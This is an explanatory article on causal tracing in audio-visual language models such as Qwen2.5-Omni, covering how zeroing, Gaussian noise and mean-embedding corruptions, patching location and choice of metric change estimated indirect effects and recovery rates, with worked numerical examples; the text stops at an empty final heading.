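# Causal tracing in multimodal language models: how zeroing, Gaussian noise and mean embeddings change estimated indirect effects

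## How does causal tracing follow information through a model that takes audio, video and text?

Causal tracing is a method for finding which internal states of a neural network carry the information behind a particular output. A researcher runs the network on an intact input and saves its internal states, then runs it on a damaged input so that it no longer gives the original answer. The researcher then puts some of the saved states back into the damaged run. If the answer returns, those states held information that can produce it. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer trained networks. Researchers developed it on text models and have since applied it to models that also take images, sound and video.

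To learn what a state contributes, one has to change it and observe the output, because attention weights, the numbers that set how much each position in the input draws on every other, are a poor guide. In the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Omni, an open audio-visual model, the weight that the last position places on video jumps at layer 31, close to the end of the network. Suharitdamrong, Awais and colleagues (2026), in *From Senses to Decisions*, blocked that attention from layer 31 onwards, and accuracy on a benchmark of questions about speakers stayed at exactly 42.24%. Despite the high weights, the model did not need that attention to answer the questions.

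The logic of causal tracing comes from causal mediation analysis, a set of statistical tools for separating the routes by which a cause produces its effect. In *Direct and Indirect Effects*, Pearl (2013, first published in 2001) uses the example of a drug that gives patients headaches. The patients take aspirin, which also acts on the disease, so the drug has both a direct effect and an indirect effect through the aspirin. The aspirin is the mediator. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) applied this idea to language models in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, using single neurons and attention heads as mediators. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) then gave the method the three-run form that later work on images and audio copied, in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*.

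### From sound and frames to a row of vectors

An audio-visual language model is a language model with two added front ends, one for sound and one for pictures. Qwen2.5-Omni is a convenient example because much of the tracing work on such models uses it, and the *Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes its pipeline in some detail.

The model resamples the soundtrack to 16 kHz and computes a mel-spectrogram, a chart of the sound's energy in 128 frequency bands, using 25-millisecond windows taken every 10 milliseconds. A neural network called the audio encoder turns the chart into a series of vectors, one for roughly every 40 milliseconds of sound. A vision encoder of about 675 million parameters cuts each frame into patches 14 pixels wide, and a small network then merges each two-by-two block of neighbouring vectors into one. A projector maps the encoders' outputs to the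 vector length that the language model uses for pieces of words. Slices of sound, pieces of pictures and pieces of words are then all represented by vectors of the same length, called tokens.

Next the model puts the tokens in order. It cuts the clip into two-second chunks and places each chunk's video tokens before its audio tokens. The written question follows the whole clip. In *Probing Cross-modal Information Hubs in Audio-Visual LLMs*, Jung, Jung and colleagues (2026) fed the 7-billion-parameter version clips that produced about 1,440 video tokens and 249 audio tokens. According to Qwen Team's *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026), the newer model still has separate encoders and interleaves the two streams, but each audio token now covers 160 milliseconds and the model inserts timestamps, written as text, among the tokens.

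The row of tokens then enters a transformer, a stack of layers that repeatedly updates one vector per token. That vector is the token's hidden state. In the notation of Meng and colleagues, the hidden state of token *i* after layer *l* is

h(i, l) = h(i, l−1) + a(i, l) + m(i, l)

where *a* is the contribution of attention and *m* that of a small feed-forward network, the MLP. The MLP works on each token in isolation. Attention computes a weighted mix of what other tokens hold and adds it to the token's own state, so it is the only place in the stack where information can move from one token to another. A causal mask restricts the traffic to one direction: a token can draw on those before it in the row and never on those after it.

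The two encoders work separately, which is useful for tracing because an audio token contains nothing about the picture when it enters the first layer. Any information about the picture that it holds at layer 15 must have come through attention, and the same is true of information about sound in video tokens. Because of the token order in Qwen2.5-Omni, an audio token can draw on the video in its own two-second chunk, but a video token can draw only on audio from earlier chunks. Video tokens in the first chunk therefore can't hold any information about sound.

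A given model may make little use of the exchange between audio and video that its architecture permits. In *SyncRA*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) swapped stretches of the soundtrack, the picture, or both in 100 videos, then had models pick the scene that was visible while someone spoke a certain phrase. Qwen3-Omni, as released, got all four versions right (the original and three swaps) for only 13.25% of the phrases. Fine-tuning on ordinary question answering raised this to 34%, and adding an objective that rewards matching sound to the picture shown at the same time raised it to 62.5%. So if tracing finds little audio information in a model's video tokens, the reason may be that they contain little.

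### Three runs on one clip

Jung and colleagues illustrate their method with a clip of people playing squash. The model picks "squash" from a list of options when given the sound, with or without the picture, but picks "tennis" from the picture alone. Audio is therefore the dominant modality for this clip, meaning that it decides the answer. They kept only clips with such a split, because if the picture alone could produce the right answer, there would be nothing to trace. Of 1,000 candidate clips for the audio-dominant condition, 349 passed the filter for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Omni.

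In the clean run, the model receives the unaltered clip and outputs "squash". The researcher saves the hidden states of all tokens at all layers.

For the corrupted run, Jung and colleagues set the raw audio to zero before it reached the audio encoder and left the frames and the question unchanged. The model then answered "tennis".

The restored run also starts with zeroed audio, but as the model runs, the researcher replaces the hidden states of the video tokens with those saved from the clean run. Copying a state from one run into the same place in another is called patching. Both runs used the same frames, so the saved video states can differ from the ones they replace only because of the audio. If "squash" becomes more likely again, the video tokens in the clean run carried information about the sound that later computation can use.

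Three quantities describe the outcome. Write P(squash) for the probability that the model gives to the clean run's answer. Then:

Total effect = P(squash) in the clean run − P(squash) in the corrupted run

Indirect effect = P(squash) in the restored run − P(squash) in the corrupted run

Recovery rate = indirect effect ÷ total effect

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the three runs give "squash" probabilities of 0.70, 0.10 and 0.25. Damaging the audio lowers the probability by 0.60 and patching the video tokens raises it by 0.15, so the recovery rate is 0.15/0.60, or a quarter. Jung and colleagues also measure how much the probability of the wrong answer, "tennis", falls after patching, which gives a second indirect effect.

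In a simpler, text-only case, Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 factual statements through GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. They used prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle", and added random noise to the vectors of the words naming the subject. The average total effect was 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one hidden state, that of the subject's last token at layer 15, in the middle of the network, recovered 8.7 points on average, or about 47% of the average total effect. When they restored only the MLP contributions at that token, the effect peaked at 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for the attention contributions, so they concluded that the MLPs recall the facts.

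The estimated indirect effect depends heavily on where within a layer one patches. Jung and colleagues tested this by restoring the audio tokens themselves, which should make nearly full recovery possible. Patching each layer's states just before attention gave an indirect effect of 63.72 points, compared with 20.96 after the MLP and 3.01 straight after attention. They had expected something like this, because the text tokens read the audio and video tokens during attention and cannot read a state restored after that step in the same layer. This implementation detail can shrink the same effect twentyfold, so raw indirect effects from two studies are hardly comparable unless both patched at the same point. Jung and colleagues chose to patch before attention.

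With that setting, restoring all the video tokens in the audio-dominant clips gave 9.61 points, compared with 63.72 points from the audio tokens. This modest effect is expected. The text tokens can attend to the audio tokens directly, so most of the audio information doesn't need to pass through the video tokens.

High recovery can also be uninformative. A transformer computes its next word from the last token's state at the last layer, so patching that state fully restores the clean answer, whatever the rest of the network was doing. The interesting recoveries are therefore farther from the output. *Refit the Probe* (2026) patched Mamba-130M, a small model of a different architecture, at the position from which the researchers read the answer. Recovery at the final layer was 1.000, which the paper treats only as a sanity check. The result one layer earlier was informative because one block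 of computation still had to run on damaged context. Meng and colleagues likewise called the strong effects at the last token in the last layers "unsurprising".

### What tracing located in three audio models

Audio language models have the design described above without the video branch, so it is easier to see what the method can show in them. *Locating and interpreting factual association in Speech Language Models* (Modica and Landin, 2025) traced spoken factual prompts through Spirit LM, which converts speech into discrete units, and found much weaker effects than for text prompts in the same model. To study how three audio models recognise attributes of a recording, *AudioLens* (Yang, Ho and colleagues, 2025) projected each model's hidden states onto its vocabulary and looked at which words came out, without intervening on the states. The results suggested that the models rely more on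 querying the audio when they need an attribute than on gathering the information at the words that mention it.

A 2026 study applied causal tracing to three families of audio models, DeSTA, Qwen and Voxtral. The clean run used the recording and the corrupted run used silence. The researchers then copied hidden states from the clean run into the corrupted run and measured how much of the original answer came back, sweeping once across layers and once across token positions. The question is worded identically in both runs, so a text token's hidden states differ between them only because of information from the recording. Recovery across the text positions therefore shows where audio information has arrived.

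The layer-wise sweep showed that audio information merged with the text gradually over many layers in DeSTA, but abruptly and late in Qwen. Two models can evidently answer the same sort of question about a recording while combining sound and text at different layers. An intervention on this fusion, such as one to stop a model from ignoring the audio, would therefore have to target different layers in each.

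In the token-by-token analysis, the last position in the sequence stood out as a bottleneck where the model retrieves the relevant information from the audio. Some positions in the middle of the prompt also had an effect. The researchers compare this effect to a query, because reaching these tokens seems to trigger the model to retrieve the audio context the task requires. This agrees fairly well with what Yang and colleagues had inferred from observation alone.

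The bottleneck at the last position is partly built in, because the model produces its answer from that position and restoring it late enough always recovers the answer. The informative part of the finding is the layer at which recovery begins there. Restoring a state also shows only that the information is present, not how it got there. The last token may have attended to the audio tokens directly, or to question tokens that had attended to the audio earlier, and patching the last token alone gives the same result in both cases.

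Suharitdamrong and colleagues studied this with attention knockout. Unlike causal tracing, which corrupts the input, attention knockout leaves the input intact and cuts chosen connections, for instance by preventing the question tokens from attending to the video tokens across a window of seven layers. If the answer's probability drops, the answer depended on that connection. In Qwen2.5-Omni, they found that audio and video tokens exchange information in the early-to-middle layers, both pass it to the question tokens in the middle layers, and the question tokens pass it to the last token in the late layers. Cutting the direct connection from audio or video to the last token barely changed that probability. The contribution of each modality depended on the task. Questions about what someone said relied on both audio and video, while visual recognition relied mainly on video.

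This seems to conflict with a last token that gets its information from the audio. The discrepancy may come from differences between the models or between the tasks. Their experiments used multiple-choice questions about video, with the answer options written after the clip, so there are many positions where information from the clip can reach the question tokens before it reaches the last token.

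Restoration also tests whether a state is enough to bring an answer back, while knockout tests whether a connection is necessary for producing it. The two methods agree at least on where in the model sound and picture exchange information. When Jung and colleagues patched ten layers at a time in the larger Qwen2.5-Omni, the effect was strongest in the middle layers.

### The input that the researcher chose

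Unlike causal tracing, knockout never needs a damaged clip. Tracing needs one because, under Pearl's definitions, an indirect effect is always measured relative to a reference value of the cause. For a drug, the obvious reference is usually no drug. It is much less obvious what should count as "no soundtrack" for a network that is built to receive output from an audio encoder.

Researchers corrupt the input in different ways. Vig and colleagues swapped a word, turning "the nurse said that" into "the man said that". Meng and colleagues added noise to the subject's vectors, the study of the three audio models used silence, and Jung and colleagues zeroed the raw input. The choice of corruption affects the probability of the right answer in the corrupted run, which is the baseline for both the total effect and the indirect effect. It also affects the restored run, because the hidden states that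 the researcher doesn't restore still come from the corrupted input. Only the clean run is independent of the choice.

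## How does the corrupted run enter the calculation of an indirect effect?

Jung and colleagues measure two indirect effects: IE-clean, the rise in the probability of the clean run's answer, and IE-corrupt, the fall in the probability of the corrupted run's answer. The corrupted run is the baseline for both, and it also determines which answer is scored in IE-corrupt. If the model labels the squash clip "tennis" when the audio is zeroed and "badminton" when it is noisy, IE-corrupt tracks the probability of "tennis" in one experiment and "badminton" in the other. If a corruption is too weak to change the answer, the corrupted answer is still "squash", and IE-corrupt is IE-clean with the sign reversed. The filter used to select clips doesn't rule this out, because it uses the model's answers to the sound alone and the picture alone, not its answer under each corruption.

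If there were only two answers, the two measures would be equal, because one answer would gain whatever the other lost. But Jung and colleagues offered 20 options. In the clips where the picture decides the answer, they zeroed the video and patched all the audio tokens of the larger Qwen2.5-Omni. The clean answer gained 8.21 points and the corrupted answer lost 13.63, so some of the lost probability went to other options.

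### The same patch under two corruptions

A language model first gives every possible answer a raw score, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. If only two answers are in play, the probabilities depend on the difference between their logits. Call this difference the margin, *m*, counted in favour of "squash":

P(squash) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m))

In an invented example, the clean run has a margin of +2, so P(squash) is 0.88. Corruption A lowers the margin to −2 and corruption B to −0.5. Patching the same set of video tokens adds 1 to the margin in both cases.

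| | Corruption A | Corruption B |
|---|---|---|
| Margin, corrupted run | −2 | −0.5 |
| Margin, restored run | −1 | +0.5 |
| P(squash), corrupted run | 0.12 | 0.38 |
| P(squash), restored run | 0.27 | 0.62 |
| Indirect effect | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| Total effect | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| Recovery rate, in probability | 0.20 | 0.49 |
| Recovery rate, in logits | 0.25 | 0.40 |

The patch raises the margin by 1 under both corruptions, yet its indirect effect is 0.15 under A and 0.24 under B. The curve that converts margins into probabilities is steepest at even odds and nearly flat at the extremes. Corruption B leaves the model close to even odds, so the same increase in margin changes the probability more than it does under A.

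Dividing by the total effect widens this gap here instead of correcting it. B's score was 1.6 times A's before the division and is 2.5 times A's after it. B did less damage, so the same repair undoes a larger share of it. In logits, the raw effect is 1 under both corruptions, and only the division makes it 0.25 for A and 0.40 for B. Both recovery rates are correct, but they are shares of different damage, because each measures how much of its own corruption's damage the patch repairs.

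Jung and colleagues report their effects in points but don't give the probabilities of the corrupted runs, so readers can't calculate exact recovery rates. For the audio-dominant clips, if the 63.72 points from restoring the audio tokens are close to the total effect, the 9.61 points from restoring the video tokens amount to a recovery of about 15%.

### Probability or logit difference

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that a patch that adds 2 to a logit can raise the answer's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the baseline. They prefer the logit difference, which is the margin in the example above. Every layer adds its output to the hidden state, and the final logits are a roughly linear function of that state, so a component can easily add a fixed amount to a margin but not to a probability.

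Research on audio-visual models uses both scales. Jung and colleagues average changes in probability, while *Who Says What* (2026) copies states from one context into another and measures the change in the difference between two answers' logits. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) divide the change in logit difference by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs, which gives the recovery rate in logits from the table.

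A logit difference compares two answers, and adding noise doesn't provide an obvious second one. Zhang and Nanda took theirs from a matching prompt with a word swapped. For the squash clip, "tennis" is a natural candidate because the model gives that answer when it gets the picture alone. Using the correct answer and "tennis" throughout would at least keep the scored answers the same across corruptions.

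The logit difference can also be misleading, because a corrupted model usually gives the wrong answer a much higher logit than the correct one. A patch that merely disrupts the computation and evens out all the logits will therefore raise the margin. Under corruption A, such a patch would move the margin from −2 to 0, a recovery of 0.50, which is twice the score of the patch that carried real information. The probability of "squash" would be less misleading, since evening out the logits across 20 options would leave it near one in twenty. Heimersheim and Nanda advise looking at several measures, including each answer's logit on its own.

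### When the ranking of token sets can reverse

Researchers who trace information often care less about the size of an effect than about which tokens have the largest one. In the two-answer example, the choice of corruption cannot change this ranking. Suppose patching set S adds 1 to the margin and patching set T adds 0.5. Whatever margin the corruption leaves, patching S produces a higher margin than patching T, and therefore a higher probability and a larger indirect effect. Dividing both effects by the same positive total effect preserves the order. So if a corruption only shifted the baseline, and each patch added a fixed amount, every score on a clip could differ between two corruptions while the order stayed the same.

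Averaging over clips can make the ranking of S and T depend on the corruption. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that S adds 2 to the margin on clip 1 and nothing on clip 2, while T does the opposite. Corruption A leaves margins of −4 on clip 1 and −1 on clip 2, so the average effect in probability is 0.05 for S and 0.23 for T. Corruption B leaves −1 on clip 1 and −4 on clip 2, which swaps the two averages. In logits, S and T tie at an average of 1 under both corruptions. So if a ranking reverses even in raw logit differences, averaged over the same clips and the same pair of answers, averaging isn't the reason.

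The remaining problem is an interaction between the patch and the damage: a patch can help more against one kind of damage than another. A mild form appears as soon as there are more than two answers. Suppose one patch adds 1 to the logit of "squash" and another subtracts 2 from the logit of "tennis". If the corruption has left "tennis" 2 ahead of both "squash" and "badminton", the "tennis" patch raises P(squash) by 0.23, compared with 0.14 for the "squash" patch. If "badminton" is 2 ahead of the other two instead, the "tennis" patch raises P(squash) by only 0.01, while the "squash" patch still raises it by 0.14. P(squash) is 0.11 in both corrupted runs, so comparing baselines would not reveal the problem.

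More serious interactions arise inside the network. A state may help only in combination with another state. Patching the first state alone then restores the answer if the corruption destroyed only that state, but does nothing if it destroyed both. Zhang and Nanda saw a similar pattern in GPT-2 small when they restored one group of attention heads, which are parallel units within an attention layer. This recovered the whole logit difference after a word swap (a recovery of 1.04) but only about half of it after noise (0.49).

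Damaging one part of a network can also change how other parts behave. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) disabled an attention layer of a 7-billion-parameter language model, and a later attention layer increased its contribution, making up for part of the loss. A component's measured effect therefore depends on what else is disrupted in the same run.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, provide a case where the baseline poorly explains why two corruption methods give different estimates. They traced factual prompts through GPT-2 XL twice, once with noise on the subject's words and once with a trained constant vector in their place. The right answer had an average probability of 30.6% in the clean run, 12.3% under noise and 8.7% under the constant. On a single prompt with these probabilities, a patch that added a fixed amount of probability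 would recover a smaller share of the loss from the lower baseline. But the best window of five attention layers at the last token recovered 42.6% under the constant, compared with a peak of 20.2% under noise. Windows centred on layers 15 to 23 recovered less under the constant (1.7%) than under noise (7.0%). A change in baseline alone is unlikely to raise one figure and lower the other.

The peak is high partly because Li and Janson trained the constant to bring the restored run as close to the clean run as possible. Their explanation for the rest is that a replacement deletes information about the input and can also insert misleading information, so that the model treats the input as a different one or as something unlike anything in its training. Any misleading information left in the unrestored states works against the patch.

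### Effects with no room to be negative

Some components push a model away from the right answer, and restoring them should give a negative indirect effect. But a probability cannot fall below zero, so IE-clean cannot be lower than minus the corrupted run's probability of the clean answer. If the corruption reduces that probability to nearly zero, IE-clean can be only slightly negative, however strongly a component pushes the model away from the right answer.

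Zhang and Nanda encountered this problem with sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 small should complete with "Mary". Earlier work had identified two attention heads that lower the probability of the right name. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the prompt by swapping a name, that probability averaged 0.03, so no head could score below −0.03. They counted a head as detected if its effect was two standard deviations from the mean, which put the threshold at −0.027. One of the two heads scored −0.022 and went undetected. With noise, the probability averaged 0.13 and both heads were detected. When they instead replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the average probability fell to 0.0005 and neither head was detected using probability, though both were still detected using the logit difference.

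A similar limit may make harmful patches look harmless in audio-visual models. Jung and colleagues also traced video-SALMONN-o1, where patching one set of 58 audio tokens in the video-dominant clips gave an IE-clean of −0.01 points and an IE-corrupt of −5.00. The right answer barely moved while the wrong one gained five points, so a reader who saw only IE-clean would conclude that the patch did nothing.

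### Dividing by a small total effect

The recovery rate is also unreliable when the corruption barely changes the answer's probability, because changes that could be noise then produce large scores. If P(squash) is 0.70 in the clean run and 0.68 in the corrupted run, a patch that adds 0.01 scores 50%, and one that subtracts 0.03 scores −150%.

Removing a modality can leave the target word's logit almost unchanged, or even raise it. *How Audio-Visual LLMs Build Their Words* (2026) measures how much sound and picture contribute to each word a model generates. In both versions of MiniCPM-o studied, silencing the audio raised the target word's logit on average. When the smaller Qwen2.5-Omni named the subject of a clip, the picture's contribution grew by about as much as the sound's fell, and the logit stayed roughly the same. A recovery rate computed on such words would have a near-zero or negative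 denominator. If the denominator is negative, a patch that raises the answer's probability gets a negative score.

*Causal Tracing of Audio-Text Fusion in Large Audio Language Models* (2026), the study of DeSTA, Qwen and Voxtral described above, assumes that when silence replaces the audio, any change in the prediction comes only from the absence of the audio signal. That may hold for the models it traced, but the MiniCPM-o results also conflict with this assumption, because silence evidently has effects of its own in that model.

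Researchers have dealt with small denominators in different ways. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, used causal tracing to study how a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model weighs conflicting sources. They capped recovery rates at the 5th and 95th percentiles, which kept extreme ratios in the data but reduced their size. Li and Janson divided the average indirect effect by the average total effect. Suppose one clip has an indirect effect of 0.15 and a total effect of 0.60, and another has 0.02 for both. The average of the two recovery rates is 62.5%, while the ratio of the averages is 27%. Dividing averages keeps the second clip from dominating the result, but it gives most weight to the clips that the corruption damaged most.

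### Averaging the results or averaging the input

Noise is random, so a single noisy run is only one sample of the damage. Pradhan and Goley averaged over ten draws of noise. Averaging the noisy inputs and running the model once would be a different experiment, because Gaussian noise has a mean of zero and the average of many noisy copies of a recording approaches the recording itself. The model would then give its clean answer and the total effect would vanish, even if every single draw had destroyed the answer.

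The same distinction applies to replacements taken from other inputs. McGrath and colleagues note that inserting the average of many activations is very different from inserting each activation separately and averaging the effects. They did the latter with 15 alternative prompts because single replacements gave very different results. Suppose that half of the replacement soundtracks give the squash clip a margin of −4 and half give it +2. P(squash) then averages 0.45, but it would be 0.27 for the average soundtrack, even if that soundtrack produced the average margin of −1. Mean-embedding replacement runs the model once on an average vector, so it is not a substitute for averaging the effects of many real replacements.

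### Restoring a damaged run and damaging a clean one

Researchers can also patch in reverse, inserting states from the corrupted run into the clean run to see whether the model still gives its original answer. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, patching clean states into the corrupted run tests whether those states are sufficient to restore the behaviour, while patching corrupted states into the clean run tests whether the clean states they replace are necessary to maintain it.

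The two tests can give opposite answers. If a model says "squash" only when its audio tokens and its video tokens both carry the sound of the ball, restoring either set alone does not recover the answer, because the other is still corrupted, but damaging either set removes it. If the model needs the sound in just one set, and either will do, restoring either set recovers the answer, and damaging only one does not change it.

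A recovery near zero is thus weak evidence that a state plays no part. *Causal Tracing of Audio-Text Fusion in Large Audio Language Models* interprets such values as no causal contribution, but a state that works only together with another would also score zero. The reverse test can also miss important states, because of the compensation that McGrath and colleagues found. Heimersheim and Nanda estimate that this compensation restores about 0.7 of the lost effect, which would leave only 0.3 visible.

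In the reverse test, the baseline is the clean run, which is the same for every corruption. The score can still depend on the corruption because the inserted states come from the corrupted run. Damage is also harder to see in the probability when the clean run's answer is confident. Subtracting 1 from a margin of +2 lowers P(squash) by 0.15, but subtracting 1 from a margin of +6 lowers it by only 0.004.

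Both tests detect only what differs between the two inputs. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with a prompt asking which country Angela Merkel leads and the same prompt about Joe Biden. Patching between them finds the components that distinguish the two people but misses those that recognise a political leader or prepare to name a country, because these behave the same way in both runs, even if the answer depends on them.

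## What do zeroing, noise and mean replacement each do to an audio or video input?

Jung and colleagues describe zeroing out the "raw representations" of the dominant modality before they enter the encoder. For sound, this could mean silence if the waveform is zeroed, or a steady hiss at medium volume if the zeros go into the rescaled spectrogram that the encoder receives, where zero doesn't stand for silence. Two researchers following this description could therefore give the model quite different audio.

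Write *x* for the array of numbers that the researcher changes. The operations are:

- Zeroing: x′ = 0
- Adding Gaussian noise: x′ = x + σε
- Replacing the input with Gaussian noise: x′ = σε
- Mean-embedding replacement: x′(i) = ē for every token *i* in the chosen set

Here ε is drawn separately from a standard normal distribution for each number in the array, σ sets the size of the noise, and ē is an average of many embedding vectors.

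A researcher can intervene on the waveform or pixels, on the preprocessed features, on the vectors that leave the encoder, or on the projected tokens that enter the language model. All later steps then run as usual on the changed values. Those steps don't generally turn zeros into zeros, so where the researcher intervenes matters as much as whether they use zeroing, noise or mean replacement.

### A silent waveform and a zeroed spectrogram

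OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper is a useful case to work through, because the audio encoder of Qwen2.5-Omni started from the weights of Whisper large-v3. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, explain that Whisper's features lie between −1 and 1, with a mean of about zero over the training data. Let *p* be the power in one frequency band during one 10-millisecond frame. Whisper's code then does the following:

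1. Compute L = log₁₀(p), after raising *p* to 10⁻¹⁰ if it is smaller than that.
2. If L is more than 8 below the highest L in the recording, raise it to that limit.
3. Set the feature to (L + 4)/4.

For an all-zero waveform, *p* is zero everywhere, so step 1 gives −10. Step 2 changes nothing because the highest L is also −10. Step 3 gives (−10 + 4)/4 = −1.5 in every band and frame.

If the researcher zeroes the features instead, each corresponds to L = −4, or a power of 10⁻⁴, which is a million times the floor of 10⁻¹⁰ (60 decibels above it). Because the value is the same in all bands and frames, the features describe a steady hiss without the random variation of real noise. In a recording whose loudest value is p = 1, the features run from −1 to 1, so 0 is the midpoint and the −1.5 of silence is below the minimum. The encoder's training data may still have included −1.5, because a recording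 that never gets louder than p = 0.01 can contain it.

Step 2 causes a problem when only part of a clip is silenced. If the loudest value elsewhere is p = 1, the silenced stretch gets a feature of −1 instead of −1.5. Silencing the loudest moment lowers the limit for the whole recording, which can also change the faintest features in the untouched parts.

Specifying that the waveform was replaced removes the ambiguity. *TAD* (2026), a method for stopping audio models from reporting sounds that aren't there, defines its silent reference as an all-zero waveform the same length as the recording. It subtracts part of the model's scores for this silent input from its scores for the real one, on the assumption that the silent scores mostly reflect the question and the model's language habits. *Causal Tracing of Audio-Text Fusion in Large Audio Language Models* also replaced the waveform, which kept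 the number of audio tokens unchanged.

Silence and a zeroed spectrogram both still give the language model vectors that differ across positions, because Whisper's encoder adds a different position signal to each time step. The encoder's final layer normalisation also rescales every vector to a standard spread before applying learned weights, so the vectors for a silent clip are about as large as those for a loud one.

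### Black frames and average-colour frames

Image processors usually rescale each colour channel with two stored constants, a mean μ and a standard deviation *s*:

feature = (v − μ)/s

where *v* is the pixel's brightness in that channel, from 0 to 1. Take μ = 0.45 and s = 0.27 as an example. A black pixel has v = 0 and a feature of −1.67, while a white one has a feature of 2.04. A feature of zero corresponds to v = 0.45, or about 115 on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

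So zeroing the pixels before this step produces black frames, and zeroing them after it produces frames in the colour set by the constants. If the constants come from a training dataset, that is the dataset's average colour. Some processors use 0.5 for all three channels, which gives mid-grey. Both versions remove every shape and all movement. They differ in brightness, and perhaps in familiarity, since ordinary footage often fades to black but rarely shows a uniform screen of average colour.

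### Zeros after the encoder

Zeroing the encoder's output bypasses the encoder's response to silence or black frames, but the projector still processes the zeros. If the projector adds constants (biases), it turns each zero vector into the same non-zero token.

Zeroing the projected tokens feeds zero vectors directly into the language model, where they can still take attention from other tokens, unlike deleted tokens. Attention scores each token that the reading token can read by comparing the reading token's query with that token's key. It then exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their total. In a layer without biases, a zeroed token has a key of zero and therefore a score of zero, and e⁰ is 1. Suppose a text token can read only one informative token, with a score of 2, and ten zeroed tokens. The informative token gets e²/(e² + 10), or 42% of the attention, compared with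 100% if the ten tokens were deleted.

The zeroed tokens don't stay at zero either. In the same bias-free layer, their queries are zero, so they attend equally to themselves and every earlier token, and receive the average of those tokens' value vectors. In Qwen2.5-Omni, where the audio tokens of each two-second chunk follow its video tokens, a zeroed audio token would contain some information about the video after one layer.

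### How much noise, and where

Replacing the input with noise removes everything about the original except its length. Adding noise leaves the original signal underneath, so information about it may remain even when the noise is loud enough that the two methods sound alike.

The usual measure of added noise is the signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR in decibels = 10 × log₁₀(signal power ÷ noise power)

At a signal-to-noise ratio of 0 decibels, the signal and noise have equal power, and at −20 the noise has a hundred times the power of the signal. A fixed σ gives a different ratio for every clip. The audio-dominant classes that Jung and colleagues used include people whispering and civil defence sirens. In an invented example, a whisper has a typical amplitude of 0.01, a siren has 0.2, and σ is 0.02. The ratio is then −6 decibels for the whisper and +20 for the siren, so the same noise nearly drowns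 out the whisper but barely affects the siren. Jung and colleagues also ran a version of their experiment with Gaussian noise on the raw input, but they don't report the noise's scale.

The signal-to-noise ratio is an average over time, even when a researcher sets it separately for each clip. If all the energy of the squash clip is in ball strikes that fill 1% of its duration, the signal during a strike has 100 times its average power. A clip with an overall ratio of −10 decibels then has a ratio of +10 decibels during the strikes, which are the part that identifies the sport. The ratio is also an average over frequencies, so it understates how much a whistle stands out in its narrow band when white noise spreads its power over all frequencies.

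Shannon's formula gives a rough upper limit on how much information can survive Gaussian noise: ½ × log₂(1 + signal power ÷ noise power) bits per sample. At a signal-to-noise ratio of −20 decibels, that is 0.0072 bits per sample, or about 115 bits per second at 16,000 samples per second. Picking one of 20 options takes 4.3 bits. A model may extract far less than the limit, but a low ratio alone doesn't show that the noise has removed the answer from the input.

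Noise also affects a waveform and a spectrogram differently. In a waveform, it mainly changes the quiet parts, because the powers of signal and noise add up on average. For example, a noise power of 10⁻⁴ in some frequency band raises the Whisper feature of a faint sound with power 10⁻⁷ from −0.75 to about 0, while the feature of a loud sound with power 0.1 stays at 0.75. Adding noise with σ = 0.5 to the finished spectrogram features typically shifts every value by 20 decibels up or down, however loud the sound was.

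An encoder can also filter out part of the noise in raw input. Each video token in Qwen2.5-Omni covers 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. Averaging 784 independent noise values shrinks their standard deviation by a factor of 28, so pixel noise with σ = 0.5 would shift the area's average brightness by only about 0.018. A trained encoder does more than compute averages, but noise partly cancels in the same way in any feature that pools over many pixels or sound samples.

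*An Empirical Analysis of Task-Induced Encoder Bias in Fréchet Audio Distance* (2026) compares how much the embeddings of several audio encoders, including Whisper, change when recordings are degraded. Whisper's normalised sensitivity to noise was 0.23, compared with 0.46 for VGGish, an encoder trained to classify sounds. The paper attributes this to Whisper's training on transcription, which favours representations that are robust to noise. But Gong, Khurana and colleagues (2023) found in *Whisper-AT* that Whisper's audio representation correlates strongly with background sounds, and that a small model on top of the frozen network could identify them. The language model therefore probably receives a weakened version of the original sound together with evidence that the recording is noisy.

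Noise added to the encoder's output or to the projected tokens skips the encoder's filtering. The researcher has to choose σ relative to the spread of the embeddings. Meng and colleagues, for example, used three times the standard deviation of the text embeddings. If the variance of the embeddings counts as signal power, the signal-to-noise ratio is 1 to 9, or about −9.5 decibels. This isn't comparable to −9.5 decibels on a waveform, because noise on a waveform passes through the encoder before it reaches the language model.

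### Which average?

Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024) fully specify their version of mean replacement in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*. They studied LLaVA 1.5, an image-and-text model that turns each picture into 576 visual tokens. They ran 50,000 ImageNet photographs through its encoder and projector, averaged all the resulting tokens into a single vector, and used that vector to replace selected tokens, such as the dozen or so that covered an object.

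Jung and colleagues cite this method for their own mean replacement. They replaced the encoder's output embeddings with "their mean embedding", but don't say which data the mean came from. If it came from the clip itself, it would still carry information about that clip. Suppose 50 of 250 audio tokens contain the sound of the ball and the rest contain background. The mean is then the background vector plus 20% of the difference between ball and background, and the model receives it at all 250 positions. A mean over many other clips would avoid this problem, though it would reflect whatever those clips have in common. The audio-dominant classes are mostly human noises such as coughing, humming and whistling, so a mean over them would lean towards human noises.

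A separate mean for each position in the frame keeps regularities such as bright sky at the top, while a single mean puts the same vector everywhere. Researchers also have to say whether they averaged before or after the projector, because LLaVA 1.5, for example, has a nonlinear projector and the two procedures give different tokens. Suppose a nonlinear step sets negative numbers to zero. Averaging −1 and 1 before that step gives 0, but applying the step first gives 0 and 1, which average to 0.5. Computing a mean in any of these ways doesn't show whether it is neutral for the language model.

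### How models respond to empty audio

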